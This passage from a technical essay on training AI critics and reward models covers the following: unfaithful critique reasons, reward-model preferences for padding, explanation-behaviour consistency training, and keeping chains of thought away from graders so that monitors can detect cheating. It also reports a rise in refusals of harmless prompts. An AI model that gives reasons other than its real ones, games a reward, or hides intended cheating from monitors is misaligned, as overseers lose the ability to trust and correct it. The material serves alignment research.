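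A policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.08% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 42.66% for the better of two GRPO versions without critiques. Most of this gain, 3.1 points, came from giving more weight to unlikely words in the revisions rather than directly from the critiques. Adding critique-guided revisions raised the average by 0.6 points, and selecting better ones raised it by another 0.7.

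### Does a successful revision confirm the flaw?

This kind of training plausibly improves explanations too. If a critic says that the startswith check is faulty, and changing that check makes the function pass, the complaint was probably right. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why accurate complaints should help most. If a solution has $L$ steps with $S$ options each, a policy that gets feedback only on whether the whole solution is right may have to search about $S^L$ possibilities. If each critique correctly identifies the first wrong step, the number falls to about $S\times L$. With ten steps and five options, that is 50 instead of almost ten million. A person also needs the correct location to check a complaint.

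Their experiment supports the argument. They asked a trained policy to revise its answers to questions it had failed in all four attempts. When told only that its solution was incorrect, it solved 7.05% of the questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.88%), but step-by-step critiques raised the share to 55.37%, so retrying alone cannot explain the success. However, only 60.06% of the step-by-step critiques counted as valid, so a high success rate across questions does not mean that each critique is valid.

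Xi and colleagues checked critiques more directly, using GPT-4o to assess 600 of them against reference solutions. All 600 had turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o judged the critique's verdict correct in 96.2% of cases and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. Because the sample contains only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often the critic invents flaws in general. Even in this sample, about 23 critiques misjudged the wrong answer and still preceded a correct revision.

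How strongly a successful revision suggests that the critique was accurate depends on how often the policy would have succeeded without it. Suppose half of a critic's complaints are real, and the policy succeeds 60% of the time after a real one. If it succeeds only 10% of the time after an invented one, 86% of successful revisions follow a real complaint. If it succeeds half the time after an invented one, because any prompt to retry would work that often, the share is 55%, and success is almost no evidence that the complaint was real. Success is therefore much better evidence on mathematics questions that a policy keeps failing than on essays that improve with any second draft.

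ECHO's results look strong on the same test. Late in training on WebShop, second attempts made with a critique scored 7.54 points higher on average than first attempts, while those made without one scored 0.23 points higher. But the test did not compare critiques with general advice, such as a reminder to read the instructions carefully, which might have helped on many tasks without identifying any flaw.

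A critique can also lead to an improvement without identifying the actual problem. Suppose a critic complains that the path function uses an outdated library. The policy switches to a newer one, which happens to compare whole path components and so fixes the security hole. The critic gets the full reward, although its critique never mentions the hole. Similarly, if a critique lists one real flaw and four invented ones, and the policy fixes the real one, training reinforces all five complaints.

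A failed revision also does not prove that the critique was wrong, because the flaw may be real and the policy unable to fix it.

### Advice for a model and explanations for a person

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* gives an example of a thorough critique that did not help. Two critics, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, reviewed a martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as a former rival for the hero, and the policy made most of them. The larger one proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. A judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the policy followed it much less (3.50 against 8.75). The researchers selected such cases to illustrate the problem and don't claim that smaller critics are better in general.

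An author might well prefer a critique that addresses what is wrong with the story as a whole. A reward based on revisions instead trains the critic to point out weaknesses that the particular policy revising the story can repair. Someone who reads the critique as a full account of the story's faults would then see only the ones that are easy for that policy to fix.

ECHO shows the opposite problem, a useful hint that explains little. Its prompt limits the critic to one or two high-level suggestions and forbids any reference to specific text in the attempt. For the path function, the critic could write "You should test boundary cases before you finish." The critic would earn a full reward if this hint were enough for the policy to find the bug, but a person would not learn where the bug is or how to confirm it. During training on WebShop, however, the share of critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro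 judged to pinpoint errors or decisions rose from 13% to 42%, which seems inconsistent with the prompt's ban on details.

The critic in ECHO also receives the score before it writes, with an instruction to treat it as final, so its critique cannot be the basis of that score. The critique is a guess at the reasons for a score the critic did not assign, and training rewards the critic when that guess is useful.

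This advice can help policies other than the one its critic was trained for. In the TAIScore study, critics trained for three different policies all helped the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model raised its score by 3.63 points, and one trained for a smaller model from another family raised it by 2.29. These results cover only language models, not human readers.

Xi, Li and Zhang's teams measured whether the policy improved, and where they assessed the critiques themselves, they relied mainly on other models. In the TAIScore study, three annotators compared pairs of finished texts for 50 prompts. They preferred the policy trained together with its critic to the one trained with a fixed critic by 36 to 5, but they did not rate the critiques. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), which also rewards critics for better revisions,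 people compared critiques and said whether they preferred one mainly for its accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructive suggestions. Their answers don't show whether they understood the flaws described. Saunders and colleagues had counted the flaws that reviewers found with and without critiques. Repeating that count with critiques written before and after revision training would show whether the training makes critiques more informative to people.

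## Whether one text can do both jobs

Every method of rewarding a critic described so far can produce scores that help the policy and reasons that mislead a person. The argument that this follows from giving one text two jobs, and is not just a fault of particular rewards, has four premises:

1. Training depends on the verdict. The policy's reward comes from the "3/10", whatever sentences precede it.
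2. Many texts fit one verdict. The bug critique and the style critique of the path function both end in 3/10.
3. Optimisation favours texts that are cheaper to write or earn more reward.
4. Nothing ties the text to the real reasons for the verdict.

If all four are true, a critic's explanations will tend to drift away from its real reasons during training, even if they start out faithful.

How far critiques drift from useful explanations during training depends on how much good reasons improve the verdicts. Suppose a careful critique takes 800 tokens and leads to the right verdict 90% of the time, while a few stock phrases take 100 tokens and precede the right verdict 85% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, training favours the careful critique. If developers also subtract 0.01 from the reward per 100 tokens to save computing time, training favours the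 stock phrases, which average 0.84 against 0.82 for the careful critique.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Developers can make training depend on more than the verdict. Meta-verification removed the reward for invented errors, and Wang and colleagues' combined reward gave no credit for a correct verdict without any of the experts' reasons. In both cases the reasons improved and the verdicts got no worse, so the first premise describes a choice that developers can change.

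However, another model usually has to judge whether a reason is good, and that model makes mistakes too. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of the flaws that a critic invents. A second checker with the same error rate would cut this to 1% if the two made unrelated mistakes. If both came from the same base model and accepted the same plausible falsehoods, the figure would stay at 10%. For example, both might accept the false claim that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets past the path check. Training would then teach the critic to make similar claims, and a third checker from the same family wouldn't help.

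This regress ends when a check no longer relies on a model's opinion. For example, running the path function with "/safedir/../etc/passwd" shows whether the critique's claim about it is true. For an essay, the regress usually ends with a person, who can check only a sample and also makes mistakes. Even a perfect check of a critique's claims doesn't show whether the critique is faithful, meaning that it gives the critic's actual reasons for the score. A critic that marks down a function for being short but cites a real bug would pass every check.

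### Computing the score from the text

If a program computes the verdict by subtracting the severities of the listed flaws from 10, far fewer texts are consistent with a given verdict. The style critique could then reach 3/10 only by assigning a total severity of seven to flaws in a docstring, a variable name and an error message, which a programmer would immediately recognize as absurd.

But the critic still chooses the severities, and the text doesn't show how. It might give the path bug a severity of 7 in a short function and 5 in a long one. The sums would be correct in both cases, but a number that is supposed to measure security risk would include a hidden two-point preference for longer functions.

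### Freezing the critic

Freezing the critic prevents training from making its reasons drift. Experts can also examine its critiques before the policy trains against it, knowing that the critic won't change.

However, freezing the critic preserves any existing mismatch between its scores and its stated reasons. If it deducts two points for short functions but cites the docstring as the reason, it will keep doing so. Training also continues to optimise the policy for the whole score, including the part the critique leaves out. In a long training run, developers will eventually want to update the critic, because a frozen one falls behind the policy, as the judge in the DeepMind study did. If they reward the updated critic only for its verdicts, its stated reasons can drift from those verdicts again.

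### Reasons that the critic needs

Training may also preserve good reasons because the critic needs them to reach correct verdicts. A critic may have to trace an example such as "/safedir_other/x" in writing to find out whether the path function is safe. If it wrote stock phrases instead, it would misjudge more functions and lose reward. The combined reward made critics' verdicts more accurate on new pairs, which fits this view.

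This ties the text to the verdict only to the extent that the text improves accuracy. In the example with 90% and 85% accuracy, careful critiques may change as few as 5% of the verdicts. For the other 95%, the critic might reach the same verdict whatever it writes, and a reward for verdicts would not keep those critiques honest. The critic may also do its useful reasoning privately before it writes. It can then work through "/safedir_other/x" in private and give the programmer a different reason.

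The objections therefore most weaken the part of the argument about whether the reasons are true. They weaken the part about faithfulness much less, because none of these measures rewards a critic for reporting what actually lowered the score.

### Three designs for the path function

Developers who want both a training signal and an explanation can combine these measures in different ways. The simplest design keeps one text and supervises its reasons. During training, experts note that the path check accepts neighbouring directories, so the critic gets a full reward for the bug critique and little or nothing for the style critique. Later, the policy trains on the score of 3, and a programmer reads the sentence about startswith. This saves work because one output serves both purposes. It relies on the critic giving good reasons for functions that no expert has examined, and on those reasons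 determining the score.

In an itemised design, the critic submits separate claims and assigns no score. Each claim includes a quotation from the function, a category from a fixed list and, where possible, a test. A program checks the quotation, runs the test and deducts points according to a table, for instance 7 for access outside the permitted directory and 0.5 for a matter of style. The bug critique quotes the startswith call and supplies "/safedir_other/x", so the function scores 3. The style critique makes three small claims, so the function scores 8.5. The false claim about the two dots leads to no deduction because its test fails. This design is stricter than Proof-Before-Preference, which had the judge itself score from its notes.

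A hidden preference can still affect which flaws the critic reports. Suppose the critic reports the path bug in every short function that has it, but in only 80% of the long ones. If these functions have no other flaws, the short ones score 3 and the long ones average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.4. The long functions then score 1.4 points higher on average, although every deduction is for a confirmed flaw and no single critique reveals the preference. The design also suits code better than essays, because a table of deductions has no obvious entry for a dull argument.

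The third option separates the two jobs. A reward model scores the function without writing anything, and an explainer, which does not affect the score, describes what raised or lowered it.

| Design | What sets the score | What the programmer reads | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reasons | The critic | The critic's own critique | The reasons are true but did not cause the score |
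| Itemised score | A program, from confirmed claims | The list of claims | The critic overlooks flaws selectively |
| Separate explainer | A reward model | Another model's account | The account is wrong about the reward model |

### Testing explanations on the reward model

An explainer's account of a reward model is a claim that experiments can test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test it by changing the answers and scoring them again. Their explainer reads a prompt and two answers, and lists behaviours that might have earned one answer the higher score, such as answering the question before giving background. It learns in three steps:

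1. GPT-4o writes lists of behaviours for many pairs of answers, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes behaviours for further pairs. Another model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both rewrites. A behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
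3. DPO makes the explainer more likely to propose behaviours that pass and less likely to propose ones that don't.

Suppose a reward model gives the faulty path function a 3 and a corrected version with a docstring an 8. With invented scores, the tests might give these results:

| Proposed behaviour | Added to the faulty version | Removed from the corrected version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares whole path components | 3 → 2.9 | 8 → 8.1 | Fails |
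| Has a docstring | 3 → 6 | 8 → 5 | Passes |

The programmer would learn that this reward model gives higher scores for docstrings and doesn't penalize the security hole. A critic whose reasons were supervised would probably have cited the hole, because an expert would. Explaining the difference between two answers also suits GRPO, which computes each answer's advantage relative to the other answers in its group.

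In one of the paper's examples, the reward model shows a similar preference. Two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 are both wrong, since v is −1. The answer with worked steps scores 4.8, and the one without them scores 2.4. The explainer's output lists the step-by-step explanation as a cause, and removing the steps lowers that answer's score by 3.6.

He and colleagues trained three explainers, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, for each of three reward models. They tested them on 300 new pairs, with three proposed behaviours per pair. These are the shares of behaviours that passed both tests:

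| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainers after imitation | Explainers after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

Training on the reward model's reactions helped every explainer, but more than half of the proposed behaviours still failed at least one test. Some of the passes may also be due to chance, because any rewrite can move the score slightly up or down. If any change in the right direction counts, a behaviour with no influence would pass each test about half the time and both tests about a quarter of the time.

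The explainers did much better on a different measure. After DPO, a judge model given one proposed behaviour picked the higher-scoring answer in 82% to 92% of cases. The explainers are therefore good at describing how the higher-scoring answer differs from the other, but less good at identifying which differences affect the score.

The regress also arises here, because the tests depend on a model that rewrites the answers. In one example, the behaviour is inviting the user to say which kind of wave they mean. The rewriter replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with this invitation, and the answer's score rose by 2.5 points. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3, so much of the rise may have come from losing the irrelevant question. Two judge models gave a sample of the rewrites average marks above 9 out of 10, but one of them,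 GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites.

Developers can use the explanations to repair a reward model. He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to identify six suspect preferences, including preferences for padding, polished wording and an assertive tone. They added these features to worse answers without improving the content, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral-7B and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of the gain for each of the three reward models, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

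### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, separate the explanation from the behaviour but use the same model for both. The model answers a general question about how it handles a type of request, and separately responds to a concrete request of that type. It doesn't see either output while producing the other. A function $\phi$ then scores how well the explanation $e$ predicts the response $y$, and reinforcement learning increases

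$$\mathbb{E}_{e,\,y}\,[\phi(e,y)]$$

Developers can do this by changing the explanations to fit the behaviour, by changing the behaviour to fit the explanations, or both.

Pres and colleagues first tried the method on imaginary coins, where they could measure the truth exactly. A model learned to generate flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, but learned to state that probability for only half of them. For 40 of the other coins, the $R^2$ between its stated probabilities and its own flips was −0.23, worse than giving the average for every coin. Explanation training on these 40 coins raised $R^2$ to 0.65. On ten coins left out of this training, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. A model can therefore follow a rule that it cannot state, and training can partly correct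 this without anyone supplying the rule.

The other experiment concerned refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model described in two or three sentences what it would and would not write for a category of requests. Gemini then used each description to invent one request the model should refuse and one it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests its description implied it should refuse. After explanation training, it refused 92%, and it still answered 99% of those it should answer.

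Changing the behaviour instead made the model safer but did not make its rules more informative. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The descriptions made an outside model slightly worse at predicting refusals before training, and worse still afterwards. Refusals of ordinary, non-toxic prompts also rose from 1% to 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that refusals of harmless prompts did not increase substantially. Training the behaviour and the descriptions together gave results in between, with a 3.5% attack success rate and much more useful descriptions.

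Consistency alone was too easy to achieve. Models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. To counter this, Pres and colleagues prompted for specific conditions and used a jury of language models with opposed ethical frameworks as $\phi$. A vague rule should divide the jury and so receive a lower average score. The training data also has to include requests on both sides of the rule. Qwen3-8B refused so rarely that a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one.

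Pres and colleagues did not train critics, but their method could be adapted to them. A critic could state how it scores functions that restrict file access before it sees any code. If it said that it looked for security holes but actually gave short functions lower scores, explanation training could change the statement to match the scores. Behaviour training would instead change the scores until security holes did lower them. The equivalent of "be safe" would be "I give worse code a lower score", which doesn't explain any score because it is consistent with all of them.

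### The cost of a separate explainer

A critic that writes its own reasons at least has access to whatever it used to judge the answer. A separate explainer has to infer the reasons from examples and can get them wrong. Even at the best pass rate in He and colleagues' study, on average fewer than half of the three behaviours shown to a reader would have passed both tests. Developers could run the tests every time and show only the behaviours that pass, but testing three behaviours would take six rewrites and six new scores, which the explainer was supposed to make unnecessary.

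An explainer also needs maintenance because it learns the behavior of one version of the reward model. Developers would have to test it and probably retrain it after each update. Even if the reward model stays the same, the policy may start to write answers unlike those in the explainer's training data.

A scorer that writes nothing may also be less accurate. Ankner and colleagues' reward models scored more accurately when they wrote critiques first. A scorer could keep this benefit by writing private notes, but developers would then have to decide whether people should see the notes and whether training should reward them.

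The explainer has no incentive to justify the score, because He et al. reward it for naming behaviours that change the score. It gains as much from exposing a preference for padding as from identifying a sound criterion. It can still learn to exploit the rewriter, for example by proposing behaviours that the rewriter tends to turn into general improvements. Using a different model for the final tests, as He et al. did, only partly guards against this.

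### Keeping a readable channel out of training

Some developers already avoid basing rewards on a reasoning model's chain of thought, the readable intermediate steps it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If a grader lowers the reward for such admissions, training may remove the admissions but not the cheating.

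OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. One of them, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This can be difficult to follow in practice. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against doing so. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The incidents therefore offer little evidence of harm, and support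 for the guideline comes mainly from earlier experiments and from the incentive that such grading creates.

The same rule doesn't transfer easily to critiques. When graders can't see a chain of thought, the model has less incentive to hide anything in it, and the reward for the answer still favours reasoning that helps with hard problems. When the reward ignores a critique's text, the critic is trained only on outcomes, which made critics' reasons vaguer. A monitor can use a long, untidy chain of thought as long as it is candid, but a programmer needs a critique that is specific and true, and critiques are unlikely to stay that way if training never rewards those qualities.

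Models can also shape a critique more easily than a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) introduced a test of whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates of 0.1% to 36.1% for chains of thought and 37.8% to 69.3% for final outputs. A critique is a final output, so an unrewarded critique gives less assurance than an unrewarded chain of thought that it reflects how the critic reached its verdict.

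The difference may not last. The earlier study found that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks reduced control over the chain of thought, but Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase that control. They expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

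For now, a critic that reasons before it writes could provide both kinds of text. Developers could reward the critique for true and specific claims and keep the chain of thought away from every grader. If the chain of thought behind a 3/10 mentioned only that the path function is short, while the critique cited the startswith call, the mismatch would strongly suggest that the critique is unfaithful. Agreement would be weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the chain of thought can also omit whatever lowered the score.
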